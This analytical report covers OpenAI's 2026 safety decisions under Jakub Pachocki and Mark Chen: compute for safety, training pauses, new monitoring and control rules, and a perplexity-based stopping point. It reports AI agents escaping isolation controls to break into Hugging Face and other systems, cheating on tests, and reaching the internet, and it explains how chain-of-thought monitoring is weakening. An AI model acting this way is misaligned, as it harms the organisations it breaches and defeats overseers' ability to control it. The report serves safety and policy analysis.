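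The 20% OpenAI promised and Chen's figure of 5% to 10% can't be compared directly because they are shares of different totals. The 20% was a share of a fixed amount, the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If, for example, the company's compute has since grown tenfold, that 20% would equal only 2% of what it has now, even if the team used all of it in a single year. Chen's figure refers to the much larger resources of 2026. At the spending projected for research and development in 2025, 5% to 10% would be worth $450 million to $900 million a year, which is about as much as all the final training runs of 2024 cost, or more.

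Chen was also describing a change in safety work's share of compute, but he didn't give the starting point. If safety work already had some compute, its total share is now higher than 5% to 10%.

The purposes also differ. The superalignment team was meant to research a problem that didn't yet fully exist. Much of the compute that moved in 2026 may simply go to monitoring training runs, an ongoing need that is likely to grow with the amount of training. This monitoring is useful, and the break-ins showed that OpenAI needed more of it, but it doesn't replace research on how to align a more capable model.

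Even a complete breakdown of computing power would depend on what OpenAI counts as safety. Chen groups alignment with post-training, and Pachocki argues that progress on alignment has usually been closely linked to general progress. His examples include reinforcement learning from human feedback, which was key to training early AI assistants. OpenAI could count the same experiment as safety work or general research.

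## How have they handled safety and the pace of research?

In a joint interview with MIT Technology Review in July 2025, Chen and Pachocki insisted that alignment was now part of OpenAI's core business and no longer the concern of one team. OpenAI had dissolved its superalignment team more than a year earlier. Chen attributed the departures mostly to personal decisions, and said the field sometimes moves away from the research a person wants to do. Pachocki said the risks they had imagined two years earlier were mostly theoretical, but many alignment problems had since become practical.

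This is a sensible way to make current products behave well. But it makes safety depend heavily on how carefully OpenAI runs its ordinary research, and in 2026 it ran some of that research badly.

### The break-ins

In July 2026 it came out that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and training data. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could attack computer systems, with some safeguards reduced so the tests would show their full ability. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls meant to isolate them and compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Harrison Dupré (2026) reported in *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* that the models were trying to cheat on their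 tests and that OpenAI did not know an agent had escaped. Anthropic and Meta later found similar breaches by their own systems.

Later, the Australian government said OpenAI had taken 84 days to notify it of a breach of the national health-care system, and The New York Times reported that employees had warned executives, including Brockman, months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI was not monitoring its models properly during training. *OpenAI Research Chief Defends Safety Record After Agent Hacks* includes both accounts and a spokesperson's reply that the company recognises that it needs to move faster on security, has slowed development and has held back models that do not meet its safety standards.

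None of that contradicts the employees, and OpenAI's announcement of 18 August supports them on the main point. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says that the company's monitoring had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, such as large reinforcement-learning runs, and had not covered every run in which models could use tools. It is unclear whether the warnings ever reached Chen or Pachocki.

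### The August pause

Right after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use internet-connected tools. It then resumed this work in stages under tighter controls. In its August announcement, OpenAI said it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold.

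The attack was only one of the reasons. OpenAI also had early evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September that Astra had reached this level, making it the first OpenAI model to receive the designation. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

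Some Astra training continued under the August measures, and the announcement mentioned no pause in pre-training, so Harrison Dupré's description of the measures as an indefinite training halt is too strong. Still, Glaese, the head of safety, said that OpenAI was "very far from everything running back to normal".

The company also rebuilt its monitoring. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or fragment of a word) it produces, and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more compute. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the monitored models, which helps explain the shift of compute towards safety that Chen later described.

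### The argument of *An Alien Mind*

In his essay of 6 September, Pachocki explains the reasoning behind a slowdown. He starts by claiming that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. Training repeats a simple optimisation step using an enormous amount of compute, and researchers then study the result much as neuroscientists study a brain. Large training runs are experiments that sometimes surprise the people running them. Based on internal results, he strongly expects that progress could continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement.

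Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether a system tries to do the task it is given, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to broad principles when its instructions conflict or its situation is unfamiliar. He worries more about value alignment in the long term, because smarter systems will keep encountering situations unlike those in their training.

Developers have two main ways of teaching models values, and he thinks both can fail. One is to reward a model during reinforcement learning for following written principles. This works well on average but depends on which situations the training covers. In the Hugging Face attack, the agents followed a rule against manipulating people but still broke into systems, against the spirit of everything else OpenAI had taught them. The other way is to shape what a model absorbs in pre-training so that it starts out with good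 habits of thought. But if developers then train it hard on very difficult goals, it can learn to turn those thoughts into excuses.

Pachocki argues that because no one has a good theory of how a model will generalise, checking the result currently matters even more than the alignment methods themselves. OpenAI has mainly bet on reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. If training rewards only the outcome and not the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to hide bad intentions there. Pachocki says OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users mainly because showing it would have created pressure to make it look good.

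Pachocki says monitoring models' written reasoning is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AI systems, many of which OpenAI has to supervise. They are also better at reasoning about their own reasoning, and stronger pre-training lets them do more without writing anything down. The effect of pre-training is awkward because he and Chen had made renewed work on it a priority. He hopes to combine the written reasoning with detectors inside the network, but expects the level of confidence in monitoring to increasingly limit AI progress.

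He considers defence the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He argues that other people's AI systems will be able to break into most infrastructure, and some may pursue aims of their own, so defenders will need powerful and aligned systems too. He adds that the need for defence must not become an excuse for recklessness. That limit is hard to apply because every laboratory can say it needs a better model to defend against the others.

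He concludes that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He wants voluntary slowdowns to become common until there are shared safety standards, which outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. He also wants governments to make international coordination a top priority.

The argument about monitoring is the most convincing part, since Pachocki is reporting a weakness in a method his own company relies on. The forecast of self-improvement is harder to assess because it rests on internal results. Pachocki says that Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but he fears that alignment won't improve fast enough. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the essay's frankness and called the loss of monitorability alarming.

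### A second pause and Chen's defence

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* that the company also decided that month not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

Chen spoke to MIT Technology Review while training was still paused. The interview appeared on 30 September under a headline quoting him, "We're not going to shoot ourselves in the foot". He denied that OpenAI was on the defensive. He said the known break-outs belonged to one cluster of activity in May and June, involving the same few models and the same flawed testing procedures, which OpenAI had since dropped. He also pointed to new monitoring of training runs and faster handoffs between the research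 and security teams.

If he is right about the cluster, there were fewer separate failures than incidents. But on the day of the interview, OpenAI reported another escape onto the public internet, apparently the one behind the pause. It was the first since the company had taken preventive measures, so the old testing procedures can't explain it. It was also early to say that the cluster was complete, because OpenAI was still reviewing its logs of agent activity back to January.

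Chen said that OpenAI would not choose to fall far behind the frontier and that its goal was to set a norm for the industry. He expects that openly available models will one day have the Hugging Face agents' abilities and that someone will misalign them on purpose. He thinks the world must prepare for this, and that OpenAI's survival matters because the company cares deeply about alignment.

### New rules and a proposed limit

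On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* outlined the idea of requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally, this documentation would amount to a safety case, an evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI called that standard an aspiration.

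OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets firmer rules for research, use by staff and public release, and requires a review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Frontier training now runs without a live internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the job stops automatically, and the company can cut off a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). These rules directly address what went wrong in the summer, but they would do less about a model that behaves well in testing and badly later, which is closer to what Pachocki fears.

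Four days later, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed a way for laboratories to agree on limits. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. For each token, one takes the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities is the loss, or log-perplexity:

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens)

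If the loss L is measured with natural logarithms, perplexity is e to the power L. A loss of 0.99, about the level of GPT-3.5 on OpenAI's test, then means that the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens. At a loss of about 0.76, where models began to solve open mathematical problems, the number is 2.1. These figures come from The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), which adds that the test text is internal OpenAI code kept out of training.

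Pachocki expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, though he doesn't know which ones. He also expects models at that level to be harder to audit, partly because they will notice more often that they are being tested. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the central proposal, in which developers would commit to a first limit based on perplexity and other measurements. They would not cross it until they reached a concrete monitoring milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors.

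That limit could matter soon. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. They found that pretraining loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Cutting the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 would have taken almost three years at the old rate, but takes less than five months at the new one.

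Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a shared limit. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their perplexity per token and makes them look closer to any fixed limit. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientific officer, objected that each company measures itself on its own code. He also warned that a cap on pre-training alone would push labs towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1 have about the same loss, 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Pachocki's measure therefore misses most of the improvement from the reasoning work he backed.

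Mowshowitz makes a similar point in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026), noting that the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although the later model was far more capable. He still considers the measure highly useful and thanked OpenAI for publishing it despite the real disadvantage to the company. His view seems right if perplexity is used as one measurement among several, as proposed. Anthropic also prefers several metrics and later published its own loss curve, so the essay has at least started rivals exchanging data.

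Pachocki took the proposal further in an interview that MIT Technology Review published on 7 December. "We must establish a stopping point," he said. He said his greatest fear was an arms race leading to systems that are generally smarter than people and that "people cannot really control" (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Calls for a 'Stopping Point' on AI*). He also said that laboratories want to slow down, but that a company acting alone risks handing control of the technology to whoever doesn't slow down (Newsroom America, 2026, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Warns of AI Arms Race, Proposes Shared Progress Metric*).

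### Who made the decisions?

Few of these decisions can be traced to either man. Chen announced July's reorganisation of the safety teams and accepted that the accidents happened while he was in charge. Pachocki signed the perplexity proposal and described weighing whether to publish the data. His September essay had some influence on company policy. The guidelines on safety cases link to it in a reference to a new era, and OpenAI quoted his call for "extreme caution" in a policy statement that backed international standards for when development should slow or stop.

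The pauses, the withholding of GPT-6.1 and the November rules are known only as company decisions. Glaese spoke publicly about the August pause, and Altman and Brockman wrote in November that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost to OpenAI". OpenAI is very unlikely to have stopped its main training runs without involving Pachocki, its chief scientist, and Chen, the head of its research organisation, but their involvement would not show who proposed the pauses or whether anyone resisted.

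### Do their positions conflict?

Chen and Pachocki mostly agree about pace, although Chen's promise to stay near the frontier sounds at odds with Pachocki's call to slow down. Both want the whole industry to slow, and neither wants OpenAI to fall far behind while others carry on. Pachocki writes in his essay that OpenAI will pause further scaling unilaterally when necessary, and Chen was defending the company during such a pause.

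They differ more in how they explain the break-ins. Chen treats them as accidents whose cause OpenAI has removed. Pachocki uses the same attack as evidence that current training can't guarantee how a model will behave in a new situation. Both explanations can be true, but better procedures would largely solve the problem Chen describes and only contain the one Pachocki describes. Their priorities also sound different. Chen said the company was now focused on delivering benefits in areas such as drug discovery and materials, while Pachocki wrote that managing the next period of AI progress was by far the most urgent task.

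Critics have directed their main objection at OpenAI as a whole. Constantin noted that Pachocki called for a slowdown on the same day OpenAI reported how much its agents were speeding up research. The loss data strengthen the point, because the steep improvement began in early 2026, after Chen and Pachocki had put new effort into pre-training. *犬猿の仲が急接近、AI大手がそろって「減速」訴える不自然さ*, in MIT Technology Review's Japanese edition, describes rival AI leaders' sudden agreement on slowing down as odd and questions whether they wanted to limit risk or repair their reputations. It attributes the hacks to defective models whose training had failed, rather than to models that were too clever.

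Pachocki had anticipated part of this in September. He wrote that steering OpenAI towards self-improvement to stay at the frontier doesn't mean he thinks the field should collectively speed up AI research greatly. If alignment advances along with general research, as he argues, a laboratory that stopped would also lose some safety work.

This answer is coherent, since a company can want a rule that binds everyone and still decline to follow it alone. But any laboratory could use the same reasoning to keep accelerating until all the others agree. OpenAI has so far shown only that it will accept short delays, such as the eleven-day pause in September. Pachocki has not said what OpenAI would do if its models reached a loss of 0.70 before anyone had agreed on a limit.
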